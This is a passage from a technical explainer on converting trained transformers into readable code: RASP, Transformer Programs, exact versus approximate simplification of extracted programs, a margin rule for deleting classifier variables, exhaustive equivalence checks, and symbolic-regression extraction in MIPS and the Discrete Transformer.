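# Making programs extracted from trained transformers readable: automated simplification, renaming and summarization

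## How a trained transformer becomes code, and why the code is hard to read

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, such as the words of a sentence or the digits of a sum. Its behavior depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good, and nobody can read those weights the way a programmer reads code. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what procedure a network carries out, has mostly relied on slow manual inspection of the weights and the intermediate values they produce. Another approach is to constrain the network during training, tightly enough that a program can afterwards convert it into ordinary code that computes the same outputs. That code is long, and its variables have names like `attn_0_3_outputs`, so researchers have added automated steps that delete unused code, shorten formulas, group values,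 and use language models to write names and summaries.

### Transformers and RASP

The input to a transformer is a sequence of tokens (words, letters or digits), with positions counted from zero. Each position has a residual stream, a running record that every layer adds to. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head compares a query from that position with a key from every position it can read, then retrieves values from the positions whose keys match the query. Feed-forward layers transform the record at each position separately. Finally, a linear classifier scores every possible answer, and the model outputs the one with the highest score.

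*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, a small programming language designed around these parts. Its two central operations, select and aggregate, together represent an attention head. Select takes a list of keys, a list of queries and a predicate, which is a rule that is true or false of any key-query pair. For each query, it marks the keys that make the predicate true. Aggregate then averages the values at the marked positions for each query. Suppose the keys are 0, 1 and 2, the queries are 1, 2 and 3, and the predicate is "key is less than query". Select marks the first key for query 1, the first two for query 2, and all three for query 3. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, aggregate returns 10, 15 and 20.

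A short program can reverse a word with these two operations. Each position selects the position equally far from the other end and aggregates the token there, so "hey" becomes "yeh". A third operation, selector_width, counts how many keys each query selects. If each letter selects every copy of itself, selector_width returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 for "hello". Operations that work on one position at a time, such as adding one to a number or testing whether it exceeds a limit, represent the feed-forward layers.

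Weiss and colleagues wrote their programs by hand. The compiler that *Tracr* (2023) describes turns such programs into the weights of a working transformer. Going the other way, from trained weights to a program, is harder, because an ordinary network is under no pressure to keep its computations separate or its rules crisp. (*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, a 2026 paper, attempts it for ordinary transformers all the same.)

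### From weights to Python

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) made the reverse direction, from trained transformer to code, tractable by changing the network. The paper defines a Transformer Program as a transformer whose weights are constrained so that it can always be translated into code.

The first constraint is on the residual stream. In a standard transformer, several heads may write to the same part of the record, which makes it hard to tell which head's output a later layer is using. A Transformer Program gives each component its own slot, so the record is a list of separate named variables. Most of these are categorical, meaning that each takes one of k fixed values, which the network stores as k digits with one set to 1 and the rest to 0. Two variables, the token and the position, exist from the start. If the network has only L layers of H categorical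 heads each, the final record is (2 + L × H) × k digits long.

Every head must then read exactly one variable each for its query, key and value. Each of the three has a gate, which is a list with a single 1 marking the variable to read. A gate can therefore select the token or the position, but not a blend of the two.

The matching rule is also discrete. Each categorical head has a predicate, a k-by-k table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in every row, so each query value matches exactly one key value. Because the output must be a category (there is no average of "a" and "b"), the head copies from a single position. If several positions match, it copies from the closest. If none matches, it copies from the first token in the sequence. This last convention differs from RASP, where an empty selection gives zero, and it matters for reading the code.

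A head that copies a single value cannot count, so Friedman and colleagues also included numerical heads, which sum the values at all matching positions. If the value is 1 everywhere, the sum is the number of matches. The converter turns each feed-forward layer into a lookup table. Each layer reads two variables and returns one category, so the converter can try every combination of inputs and record the output. With k = 16 and two categorical inputs, the table has 256 entries.

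Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts weights by small amounts and cannot work directly on all-or-nothing choices. During training, each gate and each row of each predicate therefore holds a probability distribution over its options, and the network computes with soft samples from these distributions. A temperature setting controls how soft the samples are, and Friedman and colleagues lowered it from 3.0 to 0.01 during training. A head may start with a mixture of token and position and end with almost all the weight on one of them. When training stops, discretization replaces every distribution with its most probable option.

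The remaining conversion is mechanical. The converter writes each predicate as a Python function made of `if` branches, followed by calls to library functions that select and aggregate. It writes each feed-forward layer as a lookup function. It also simplifies the code slightly by putting query values that match the same key in one branch, making the most common output of a lookup table the default, and printing tokens instead of their index numbers where a variable can only hold tokens. The classifier remains a table of real-valued weights. In their conference talk, Friedman and colleagues therefore described the whole program as a "discrete feature extractor" followed by a "continuous feature classifier".

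### One input through a two-head program

The smallest example in the paper solves a toy version of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the input itself. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The right answer is the number that followed that letter earlier in the input, or a label meaning "unknown" if the letter hasn't occurred before. For the input "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1.

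Friedman and colleagues trained a network with two layers, one categorical head in each, and no feed-forward layers. The training sequences were ten tokens long, including a start marker at position 0. The vocabulary also had ten tokens: four letters, four numbers, the start marker and a padding marker. So k is 10 for both positions and tokens, and the final record holds four variables, or 40 digits. A mask prevents each position from drawing on itself or any later position. Of five training runs, they kept the one with the lowest test loss, which answered every held-out test example correctly.

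The first head uses positions for both query and key, and copies tokens. Friedman and colleagues print one branch of its predicate with the condition `q_position in {2}` and the result `k_position == 1`, which means position 2 reads position 1. Most of the other branches also select the previous position, so the head copies the token there. The second head uses the current token as its query and the first head's output as its key, and also copies tokens. Its branch for the letter "a" matches any position where the first head wrote "a", meaning any position just after an "a". For "a1b2b2a", the two heads work as follows.

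| Position | Token | First head reads position | First head's output | Second head reads position | Second head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | 0 | start marker | 0 | start marker |
| 1 | a | 0 | start marker | 0 | start marker |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | a | 0 | start marker |
| 3 | b | 2 | 1 | 0 | start marker |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | b | 0 | start marker |
| 5 | b | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | b | 0 | start marker |
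| 7 | a | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Only the result at position 7 matters, and the token there is "a". The first head wrote "a" at only one earlier position, position 2, where the token is 1. If the input had ended in "b", positions 4 and 6 would both have matched, and the second head would have chosen position 6 because it is closer. Both positions hold a 2, so the choice would not have affected the result. Interpretability researchers call this two-step arrangement an induction head and have also found it in ordinary transformers.

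The start markers in the last column come from the fallback rule. At position 3, the letter "b" has not occurred before, so no key matches and the head falls back on the first token. The classifier can then treat a start marker as a sign that the answer is "unknown". Numbers also fall back on the first token. The predicate pairs every number with the padding marker, which never appears among the earlier outputs, so the match always fails. Only someone who knows both the library function and the possible inputs could tell that this branch, which looks like a search for padding, in practice means "read position 0".

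For each candidate answer, the classifier adds up four weights, one for the value of each variable: token "a", position 7, first output 2 and second output 1. It returns the answer with the largest total.

Friedman and colleagues call the Python program "functionally identical" to the transformer, meaning the discretized transformer. The soft network trained by gradient descent can give different answers. For this reason, *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) tests the soft model, the discretized network and the extracted code separately. In one of its addition models, discretization removed most of the accuracy. The extracted program also reproduces the discretized network's mistakes. In the original paper, the best program for ranking tokens by frequency got 75.69% of tokens correct.

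### Why exact code is still hard to read

In their talk, Friedman and colleagues illustrated the goal with a three-line program for reversing a sequence, which computes the mirror position, selects it and copies the token. The reversal program that training found has 713 lines, including library functions, even after they pruned it from 1,893. Their pruned sorting program has 635 lines. The learned reversal program was trained on sequences of at most eight tokens and gets 99.79% of tokens right, whereas the three-line version works at any length.

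Some of the code's length comes from repetition. A person would write the first head of the in-context program as "key equals query minus one", but the converter has only a ten-row table, which it prints as eight branches. A head that does the same job in a bracket-matching task with sixteen positions takes fifteen branches.

The names are a separate difficulty. `attn_0_3_outputs` identifies the output of head 3 in layer 0 but not what the output is for. The values can be just as opaque. In a program for the double-histogram task (for each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often), one numerical head counts the copies of each token, and a lookup table maps a count of zero or one to category 4 and any higher count to category 0. The 4 is a code learned in training rather than a quantity, and a reader has to check the classifier weights to see how it affects the output.

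The hardest problem for the reader is that the program's answer seldom depends on just one variable. In the double-histogram program, a 0 from that lookup table raises the scores of the answers 1 and 2 and lowers the scores of larger ones. This makes sense because, in a short input, a token that occurs many times leaves little room for another that occurs equally often. But the effect is small, and other variables also change the scores. The best reversal program has three layers, each with eight heads and two lookup tables, so thirty computed variables contribute to every score, along with the token and the position. A reader could understand each of the thirty functions and still be unable to explain how the program reverses a word.

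Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the learned programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive". For harder tasks, they suggest thinking of a program as a collection of feature functions, each interpretable by itself, rather than as a single algorithm. They propose using an ordinary debugger to set a breakpoint, run an example and look at the intermediate values. This improves on inspecting weight matrices, but a debugger follows one input at a time, and a reader usually wants to know what happens on all of them. In both the paper and the talk, they leave methods for analysing the programs automatically to future work.

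### Exact simplification, approximate simplification and annotation

Any such method changes the code or adds words to it, and what a reader can conclude from the result depends on which it does. The domain of a claim is the stated set of inputs that the claim covers. Faithfulness is agreement between a program or description and what the network computes, usually relative to a domain. It does not depend on getting the task right.

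An exact simplification changes no output on the stated domain. For example, the converter merges two query values into one branch when they match the same key, which preserves the output for every input. Replacing the second head's search for padding with "read position 0" is also exact, provided that padding never precedes a real token. Exactness is a strong guarantee, and one can verify it either by argument or by running the old and new code on every input in the domain.

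An approximate simplification may change some outputs, but its author accepts it because a measured error stays under a limit. For example, one might delete all small classifier weights and find that the answers stay the same on 99% of a test sample. That figure describes only the sample and doesn't guarantee the same answer on any particular input, especially a rare one.

Annotation covers names, comments and summaries. The computer ignores these, so they can't break a program, and testing the program's outputs won't reveal false ones. Somebody has to check them against the code.

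The in-context program shows how easily the three are confused. Friedman and colleagues say in their talk that the first head makes each position copy the token before it. This is correct for positions 1 to 8. But the printed predicate puts position 9 in the same branch as position 1, which returns `k_position == 0`, so position 9 reads the start marker instead of the token at position 8. (Position 0 has no token before it and defaults to itself.) The summary therefore holds for inputs of up to nine tokens but is false at the last position of ten-token inputs, the length used in training.

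Suppose an automated tool ignored the exception and replaced the eight branches with "key equals query minus one". The second head would behave as before, because there is no later position to read the first head's output at position 9. But the classifier also adds a weight for that output, which would now be a number instead of the start marker. Whether any answer changes depends on the classifier's weights, so it can't be determined from the code of the two heads. It can be determined by running every possible input. A ten-token input contains five letters, which allows 4⁵ = 1,024 arrangements, and each of the four letter types goes with one of four numbers, which allows 4⁴ = 256 assignments, so there are at most 262,144 full-length inputs. If no answer changed on these or on the shorter inputs, the replacement would be an exact simplification on that domain. If a few answers changed, it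 would be an approximate simplification with a known error rate. If the tool only renamed the variable to `previous_token` and nobody ran the check, the program would work as before, but the name would mislead readers about position 9.

A similar slip occurs in a program for checking two kinds of brackets. A lookup table assigns the code 13 to an opening bracket followed directly by a closing bracket of the wrong kind, and a head in the next layer passes this result on. Friedman and colleagues' comment above the head describes it as a check for such mismatched pairs. The head's predicate matches the code 13 at fifteen of the sixteen positions, but at position 3 it matches the code 4, which the table assigns to other pairs, including two closing brackets of the same kind in a row. The comment was written for a figure, where leaving out an oddity is reasonable. The odd branch is visible in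 the printed code, but a reader who has only the comment would not know to look for it.

Transformer Programs were meant to take the guesswork out of interpretation. Friedman and colleagues objected that existing methods, applied to a network after training, gave partial and sometimes misleading accounts of it. Code that a converter derives mechanically from the weights answers that objection. But hardly anyone can follow 713 lines of such code, and each step that makes it shorter or more familiar could also make it less faithful to the network. We therefore need to ask how much guesswork each step reintroduces, and whether anyone has checked.

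## Removing unused code and redundant lookups from a sorting program

Sorting is convenient for studying simplification because a person can write a short solution and the possible inputs are few enough to run a program on all of them. Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs that read up to eight tokens, including a start and an end marker, and return the symbols in order, so that 3, 1, 4, 2, 4, 0 becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4. The program they examine in detail has two layers with four attention heads each and gets more than 99% of tokens right. It is about 300 lines of Python, not counting the classifier weights.

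Weiss and colleagues had already written a sort by hand in RASP. It compiles to two layers with one head in each and works for any length and any alphabet. Leaving the markers aside, it amounts to this:

```
before = select(tokens, tokens, <) or
         (select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <))
place  = selector_width(before)
output = aggregate(select(place, indices, ==), tokens)
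```

For each token, `before` selects all smaller tokens and any equal ones that appear earlier in the input. The number of selected tokens is the token's position in the sorted sequence. For "cbab", the counts are 3, 1, 0 and 2. Each output position then fetches the token whose count equals that position, which gives "abbc".

Clutter accounts for only some of the difference between these few lines and 300. A Transformer Program's predicate pairs each query value with a single key value, so no head can use "less than". To count everything smaller than a 4, the program would need four numerical heads, one each for the 0s, 1s, 2s and 3s. Friedman and colleagues tried looser predicates in preliminary experiments and got similar accuracy, but found the models harder to understand.

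The network may also sort by a different method. When Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on sorting, models with one layer and two heads averaged 99.9% accuracy, slightly better than the 99.8% of models with the two layers that their hand-written solution requires. Attention in the one-layer models was close to uniform. They concluded that these models count how often each symbol occurs and compute the output at each position from the counts, which is feasible only with a small alphabet. If a Transformer Program had learned that method, a faithful simplifier would have to print it, even if the hand-written sort looks neater.

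### What the converter already prunes

Besides merging branches and giving tables a default output, the converter itself shortens tables that read the same variable twice and removes branches that no input can reach. Friedman and colleagues give line counts before and after these steps, but only for the best-performing program on each task. For sorting, that program is larger than the 300-line one and has three layers, with eight heads and four lookup tables per layer. The counts include library functions, and an automatic formatter limited every line to 88 characters before the lines were counted.

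| Task | Lines before | Lines after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting copies of each token | 324 | 160 | 51% |
| Double histogram | 1,309 | 423 | 68% |
| Sorting | 1,503 | 635 | 58% |
| Ranking tokens by frequency | 1,880 | 666 | 65% |
| Reversal | 1,893 | 713 | 62% |
| Two kinds of brackets | 5,406 | 733 | 86% |
| One kind of bracket | 9,975 | 892 | 91% |

The bracket programs shrink most, partly because of the size of their tables. A table with l inputs, each taking one of k values, has k^l entries. With two inputs, a sorting table has 64 entries (k = 8) and a bracket table has 256 (k = 16), but the token variable in the bracket tasks rarely uses all sixteen values. In the two-bracket program, one table reads the current and previous tokens. Four kinds of bracket can form only 16 pairs, and the printed function lists 12 of them and returns a default for everything else.

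Another way to get a shorter program is to train a smaller network. Friedman and colleagues' best sorting program computes 36 variables (eight heads and four tables in each of three layers). When they left out numerical heads and tables, their best sorting model had two heads and two tables per layer, or 12 variables, and got 99.99% of tokens right, compared with 99.83% for the larger one. Sorting therefore doesn't need much of the larger program's code, which is there because the architecture had room for it.

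### Five exact simplifications

The converter's pruning works mostly inside one function at a time. Compilers also compare functions with each other, and their standard methods work on extracted programs too. Friedman and colleagues' pruning includes two of the five methods described here, removing unreachable branches and a special case of dropping a table input. They report no figures for the others.

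A simplifier finds unused code by working backwards from the program's final answer. It marks the variables that determine the answer, then marks every variable used to compute them, and repeats this until there are no new variables to mark. It then deletes the lines that compute unmarked variables. The gates of a Transformer Program keep the list of dependencies short and complete, whereas in an ordinary transformer almost every variable would be marked.

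The marks have to pass through several layers. Friedman and colleagues used a debugger on a sorting program and found a second-layer head that copies its value from a first-layer head. Together the two heads carry a token from an early position to later ones and a token from a late position to earlier ones. Deleting the first-layer head because its output looked useless by itself would have broken the pair. Such chains are common in the three-layer programs Friedman and colleagues examined for all seven tasks, where 58% of the third-layer categorical heads copied the output of an earlier head and another 17% copied the output of a table.

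To remove branches for impossible values, the simplifier makes a pass in the other direction, starting with the values that tokens and positions can take. A categorical head only copies, so its output can take only the values that its source can take. The source includes the first token, which the head copies when nothing matches. For a table, the simplifier looks up every combination of possible inputs and collects the results. It can then delete any branch or table entry whose input values never occur.

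This method is safe but leaves some unreachable entries in place, because it considers each variable separately. Suppose a table in the sorting program reads the token and the position. Without padding, the token takes seven values (five symbols and two markers) and the position takes eight, so the method keeps 56 of the 64 entries. But the start marker occurs only at position 0, symbols only at positions 1 to 6, and the end marker only at positions 2 to 7. Listing the pairs that actually occur leaves 1 + 30 + 6 = 37 entries. Listing reachable combinations helps even more with tables that read counts. A first-layer numerical head in this program returns at most 8, but a later head that sums such counts can return up to 64 by Friedman and colleagues' bound. A table that reads two such sums has 65 × 65 = 4,225 entries, and short input sequences can reach only a fraction of them.

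Two heads are duplicates if they have the same type and predicate and read the same key, query and value variables. The simplifier keeps one of them, redirects to it every line that read the other, and adds their classifier weights. It should remove impossible values first, because predicates that differ only in a branch for padding are equivalent on unpadded inputs. If two heads differ only in the value they copy, the program can share the select step and keep separate aggregate steps. Weiss and colleagues' compiler similarly puts aggregations with the same selector and layer into one attention head.

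A table input is redundant if changing it never changes the result. Suppose a 64-entry table has two inputs with eight possible values each. To test the second input, the simplifier checks whether the eight entries for each value of the first input are all the same. If so, it can remove the second input and shrink the table to eight entries. The check can ignore entries for input combinations that cannot occur.

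When one table reads the output of another, a single table can sometimes replace both. Suppose f reads two variables with eight possible values each, and g reads only the output of f. The simplifier computes g(f(a, b)) for all 64 pairs and stores the results in a new table. It can then delete f, provided nothing else reads it. If g also reads a third variable, merging the tables makes the program longer, because the combined table needs 8³ = 512 entries instead of 128. Merging is therefore worth doing mainly after the simplifier has removed redundant inputs.

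Each of these changes can make another possible, so the simplifier repeats them until a full round changes nothing.

### From ten lines to three

The invented program below needs all five. Its inputs are a start marker followed by the symbols x, y and z, without padding. Every categorical variable has room for eight values, and `previous` means that the key position is one less than the query position.

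```
p = select(positions, positions, previous)
a = aggregate(p, tokens)
q = select(positions, positions, previous)
b = aggregate(q, tokens)
r = select(tokens, tokens, equal)
n = aggregate_sum(r, ones)
u = table_1[a, positions]
v = table_2[u]
w = table_3[n, b]
output = table_4[v, b]
```

`table_1` turns x into 0, y and z into 1, and the start marker into 2. For padding, it returns 0 at even positions and 1 at odd ones. `table_2` turns 0 into 5, and both 1 and 2 into 3. `table_4` returns "yes" if `v` is 5 and `b` is not y, and "no" otherwise.

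Tracing back from `output` marks `v` and `b`, then `u` and `q`, then `a`, and finally `p`. The trace never reaches `w`, and only `w` uses `n` and `r`, so all three lines can be deleted. The line for `q` repeats the line for `p`, which makes `b` a copy of `a`, so `q` and `b` can be deleted too. The five remaining lines are `p`, `a`, `u`, `v` and `output`.

Since `a` copies a token and the inputs contain no padding, the padding entries of `table_1` can't occur. They were the only entries in which the position made a difference, so the table no longer needs the position. Now `u` depends on `a` alone, and so do `v` and `output`. Working out the answer for the four values that `a` can take gives one small table:

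```
p = select(positions, positions, previous)
a = aggregate(p, tokens)
output = table_5[a]      # x: yes; y, z, start marker: no
```

The program outputs "yes" wherever the previous token is an x. The three tables that affected the output had 64 + 8 + 64 = 136 entries, and the new one has four. The outputs on unpadded inputs are unchanged. With padding, the original program could output "yes" after a padding marker at some positions, and `table_5` has no entry for that case.

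### Why the classifier keeps almost everything

The invented program is easy to shorten because its last line reads only two variables. The classifier at the end of a Transformer Program reads all of the program's variables. In the best sorting program, these are 36 computed variables, the token and the position. With eight possible answers, a categorical variable needs 64 weights (eight values times eight answers), so the program ends with more than 1,700 real numbers. Training minimizes only the prediction error, which doesn't force unhelpful weights to be exactly zero. Tracing back from the answer therefore marks every variable as needed, and the simplifier deletes nothing.

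The simplifier can remove a few variables from the classifier without changing its answers. Let w(v, c) be the weight that value v of a variable adds to answer c. If w(v, c) = a(c) + b(v) for every value that can occur, then b(v) adds the same amount to every score and can't affect which is highest. The simplifier can store a(c) once as a fixed bonus for each answer and remove the variable. A variable that has the same value on every input always meets this condition. Learned weights for a variable that changes will almost never meet it exactly.

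The simplifier can also merge a lookup into the classifier's weights. If table g reads only variable f, and only the classifier reads g, the simplifier can delete g and give f the new weights w_f(v, c) + w_g(g(v), c). The scores stay the same except for rounding, which might change the result of an exact tie. This shortens the code and so improves its line count, but the program may be harder to understand, because the rule that g expressed is now in a table of real numbers, where a reader is less likely to notice it.

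This reference calls a simplification exact if it preserves the answer with the highest score. A simplifier can therefore delete even a variable with nonzero weights, as long as removing it never changes that answer. If the simplifier had to preserve the whole list of scores, it could delete hardly any variables.

### The margin rule

A simple bound shows when a contribution is too small to decide anything. Let s(c) be the original score of answer c at some position, and let r(c) be the part of it that a simplification removes. Suppose r(c) lies between −d and d for every answer. Let t be the answer with the top score, and suppose it leads every other answer by more than 2d. Then, for any other answer c:

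s(t) − r(t) ≥ s(t) − d > s(c) + d ≥ s(c) − r(c)

So t is still the top answer. The factor of two allows for the worst case, in which t loses d and its nearest rival gains d. With a lead of exactly 2d, the two could tie.

When the condition fails, removing a variable can change the program's answer, as in an example from Lee and colleagues' program for ranking tokens by frequency. At one output position, answer 4 scored 14.353 and answer 3 scored 7.310, a lead of 7.043. One variable had contributed −1.445 to answer 4 and −8.584 to answer 3. Removing it would make d at least 8.584, so the rule would require a lead of more than 17.168. Without the variable, answer 3 would score 15.894 and answer 4 would score 15.797, so the program would answer 3 instead of 4. The correct answer was 3, so someone who judged a simplification by its accuracy on the task might count this deletion as an improvement,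 although the shorter program would no longer give the network's answer.

The bound is often stricter than it needs to be, since only differences between the answers' scores matter. If a variable always adds 5 to every score, d is 5, but deleting the variable never changes which answer wins. A simplifier can get a better bound by replacing the variable's contribution with a constant instead of zero. Say the weights for one answer range from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the variable's value. Deleting them changes the score by up to 0.5, but replacing them with 0.3 changes it by at most 0.2. If the weights for the other answers vary no more than this, the required lead falls from 1.0 to 0.4.

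A small weight can also have a large effect, because a numerical variable contributes its weight times its value. A weight of 0.1 on a sum that reaches 64 can move a score by 6.4. When a simplifier removes several variables, their limits add up, so removing twenty variables with a limit of 0.1 each requires a lead of more than 4.

The rule applies only to what the classifier adds up. If a later head also reads the variable, deleting the line that computes it could make that head copy a different token, which might change the scores by far more than d. In that case, the simplifier can remove the variable's classifier weights but has to keep the line.

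The rule requires running the original program once over the domain and recording each input's smallest lead at any scored position. Match accuracy, the share of inputs on which both programs agree at every scored position, is at least the share of inputs whose smallest lead exceeds 2d. The same recorded leads can be used for every deletion being considered. If this lower bound is 100%, the deletion is exact on that domain. If it is lower, the deletion may still be exact, but the only way to find out is to run the shorter program.

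Deletions that are safe separately may not be safe together. Suppose the top answer leads by 1.0, and two variables each supply 0.6 of that lead. Removing either one leaves a lead of 0.4 and the same answer, but removing both gives −0.2 and changes the answer. A simplifier will delete whichever variable it tries first and keep the other, so the order of the tests determines which program the reader sees. Both versions give the network's answers, but neither shows that the network computes the result with a backup, which would matter to anyone planning to edit one of the two heads.

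### Running both versions on every input

For the sorting program, nobody has to rely on bounds. The classifier's list of answers contains the symbols 0 to 4 and three markers, and the start and end markers take up two of the eight positions, so an input contains one to six symbols. That makes 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,530 sequences. (Friedman and colleagues report sampling 20,000 distinct inputs for every task, which is more than these settings allow, so their sorting data must have differed from that description in some respect.) A short loop can compare two versions on all of them:

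```
for n in range(1, 7):
    for symbols in itertools.product("01234", repeat=n):
        x = [START, *symbols, END]
        if old.run(x) != new.run(x):
            print(x)
```

If the loop prints nothing, the simplification is exact on this domain, whatever method produced it. Otherwise, the reader can compare the two programs line by line on an input where they differ. Running the loop after every simplification step shows which step caused the difference.

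The loop deliberately ignores the correct sorted order, because a faithful simplification has to repeat the original program's mistakes. The 19,530 inputs contain 112,305 symbols to place, so even a program that places 99% of them correctly could make around 1,100 mistakes. Lee and colleagues ran a related check on counting models over 335,922 inputs, but they compared the answers with the task's definition, which shows whether a model is correct. Comparing two programs doesn't require a definition of the task, so it also works when nobody can write one down.

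Checking a sample of sequences is much weaker than checking all 19,530. Friedman and colleagues' test sets hold 2,000 inputs. If a simplification changed the answer on one sequence, a random sample of that size would miss it about 90% of the time. If it changed 20 answers, the sample would miss all of them about 12% of the time. Even when every sequence is checked, the average can hide failures on short ones, because 80% of the sequences have six symbols. A program that failed on every one-symbol input would still have a match accuracy of 99.97%. Reporting accuracy separately for each length would expose the failure.

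Checking every input soon becomes impractical. Friedman and colleagues also trained sorting programs with a 16-token vocabulary and 16 positions. Excluding the markers, each input has up to 14 symbols drawn from a set of 13, which gives more than four quadrillion possible inputs. Checking them all at a million per second would take about 135 years. A logic solver can sometimes cover a domain without listing its members, but this can also take considerable computation. The alternatives are to use the margin rule, argue from the code, or choose a smaller domain.

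Checking simplifications on a smaller domain can lead the simplifier to delete code that matters only for inputs outside it. For example, a program might accept up to fourteen symbols and contain a table that returns 1 if the input has at least seven 0s and returns 0 otherwise. If someone checks simplifications only on lengths one to six, the table always returns 0, so the simplifier deletes it along with the head that counts the 0s, and all 19,530 comparisons succeed. Given seven 0s in a row, the original table returns 1, but the shortened program no longer counts the 0s. The two programs' answers differ if the classifier gives that 1 enough weight.

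The same problem occurs in the in-context program. A check that stopped at nine tokens would have missed the exception at the tenth and allowed the first head's branches to be replaced with "key equals query minus one".

The eight-position sorting program is safer in this respect because six symbols and two markers fill all its positions, and the position variable has no ninth value. For a network that accepts longer inputs than anyone checked, the simplifier can add a first line that stops the program when an input has more than six symbols, which enforces the limit even if nobody reads the code, unlike a comment.

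## Reducing extracted arithmetic to short formulas in the Discrete Transformer

Lookup tables are a clumsy way to store arithmetic, because a reader has to spot the pattern in the entries to see that a table adds its two inputs. Symbolic regression looks for a short formula that fits the entries, trying different combinations of operations as well as adjusting constants. Ordinary curve fitting only adjusts the constants in a formula that someone has already chosen.

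*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Discrete Transformer, which is related to the Transformer Program but computes with ordinary numbers instead of categories. Its extracted programs are usually a few dozen lines long, and many reduce to one line of algebra. However, much of each program consists of formulas and labels that fit the network's behavior on a sample of inputs, whereas Friedman and colleagues' converter copies its tables directly from the discretized network.

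### Formulas from integer states

*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method's predecessor, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which turns a recurrent network into Python. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that solves the task, then checks whether the hidden states fall into clusters that stand for bits or whole numbers. If they do, a lookup table can describe every update, and MIPS looks for a formula that reproduces the table.

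In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states form four tight clusters, which represent two bits. MIPS found that one bit is the output digit and the other is the carry. The new carry is `b+c+d>1`, where `b` is the old carry and `c` and `d` are the digits being added. Michaud and colleagues used a program-verification tool to prove that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones outside the test set.

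MIPS also simplifies the network before extraction. Multiplying the hidden state by an invertible matrix and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the outputs unchanged, so MIPS can choose the version with the simplest weights. For a network that sums the last five inputs, the program extracted without this step starts its five variables at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and contains lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With the step, each variable holds one of the last five inputs, and the output is `a+b+c+d+e`.

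The two programs are exactly equivalent. If the input is a 1 followed by zeros, the first program outputs 1 five times and then 0, by which time all five variables are back at their starting values. Its updates only add and subtract, so the effects of separate inputs add up, and the output is always the sum of the last five inputs. MIPS's final rounding step, by contrast, can alter the outputs, because it changes any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

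MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. It solved 17 of the 18 tasks assigned to linear regression and 10 of the 15 assigned to Boolean formulas, but only 5 of the 27 assigned to general symbolic regression. According to the preprint by Michaud and colleagues, the symbolic regression search tries formulas of up to six symbols and accepts one that fits 100 data points. If no formula fits, MIPS inserts a placeholder so that the program still runs, and the wrong answers reveal the failure. MIPS also failed on some networks because their hidden states were noisy or varied continuously, as in tasks that require finding the most frequent number so far.

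### Numbers, pointers and small arithmetic units

As in a Transformer Program, each component of the Discrete Transformer writes to its own slot in the residual stream and learns which slots to read. Each slot holds a single number, such as 3 or 0.27, and these values don't need to be converted into whole numbers first.

An attention head compares a query number with the key number at each position it can read. It encodes each number as a vector, multiplies the query and key vectors to get a score, and adds a learned bias that depends on the distance between the positions. Training pushes the head towards choosing one position, from which it copies a number unchanged, so the feed-forward layers do the arithmetic.

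Each feed-forward layer consists of separate sub-MLPs, small neural networks that usually take two numbers and return one. Two inputs are enough for many operations, but not all. In a small model trained to compute the parity of the last three bits (whether the number of 1s is odd), Zhang and colleagues got a root-mean-square error of 0.469 with two inputs per sub-MLP and about 0.000003 with three. But giving sub-MLPs more inputs than they need makes the formula search harder.

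The Discrete Transformer's final output is a weighted sum of all the variables, so almost any change in a coefficient changes the output. In Friedman and colleagues' classifier, small changes in the scores often leave the chosen answer the same. If the correct answers are whole numbers, rounding the output can correct errors below 0.5, but this doesn't work for quantities that vary continuously, such as the height of a falling object.

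### Which extraction steps are exact

Zhang and colleagues first drop output weights below a threshold. They then trace the remaining variables back to the input, much as a compiler does when removing unused code, and replace each variable with a description of how the network computes it.

Hypothesis tests on a validation set determine how each attention head is described. The "fixed offset" test checks whether a head concentrates its attention on the position a fixed distance back. The "windowed extrema" test checks whether a head usually selects the largest or smallest value among the last few positions. When a head passes a test, the matching primitive, a ready-made operation with a fixed meaning, replaces its learned calculation.

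Both tests allow exceptions, so the first could label the first head of Friedman and colleagues' in-context program "fixed offset 1" and omit the head's odd behavior at the last position.

Zhang and colleagues record the inputs and outputs of sub-MLPs and pass them to PySR, a symbolic regression tool. PySR represents formulas as trees of variables, constants and operations, and repeatedly alters and recombines the better ones. The search involves chance, so they fix its random seed at 42. This makes the result repeatable but doesn't show whether another seed would give a different formula. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which also applies symbolic regression to a trained network, instead uses 50 independent runs and reports how often each component of the formulas recurs.

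Once every variable has a description, substitution produces one long expression, and an algebra library called SymPy simplifies it.

| Step | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Dropping small output weights | Approximate, set by a threshold |
| Labelling heads | Fitted to attention on validation data |
| Finding formulas for sub-MLPs | Fitted to sampled inputs and outputs |
| Substituting definitions backwards | Exact, given the labels and formulas |
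| Expanding and collecting terms | Exact, apart from numerical rounding |
| Changing 0.99 to 1 or 0.006 to 0 | Approximate |

The exact steps preserve the output of the earlier steps, including its errors, so Zhang and colleagues claim only that the final expressions "approximate the Discrete Transformer's behavior with high fidelity" on the relevant inputs. They contrast this with the aim of Transformer Programs, which they describe as faithful decompilation.

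### A sum with a spare head

The program for `sum_last2`, which adds the current and previous numbers, shows these steps on a small scale. Without the array handling, the printed code is:

```
V0 = input
V1 = V0, one position back      # head 0
V2 = V0, one position back      # head 1
output = 1.00 * V0 + 1.00 * V1 + 0.01 * V2
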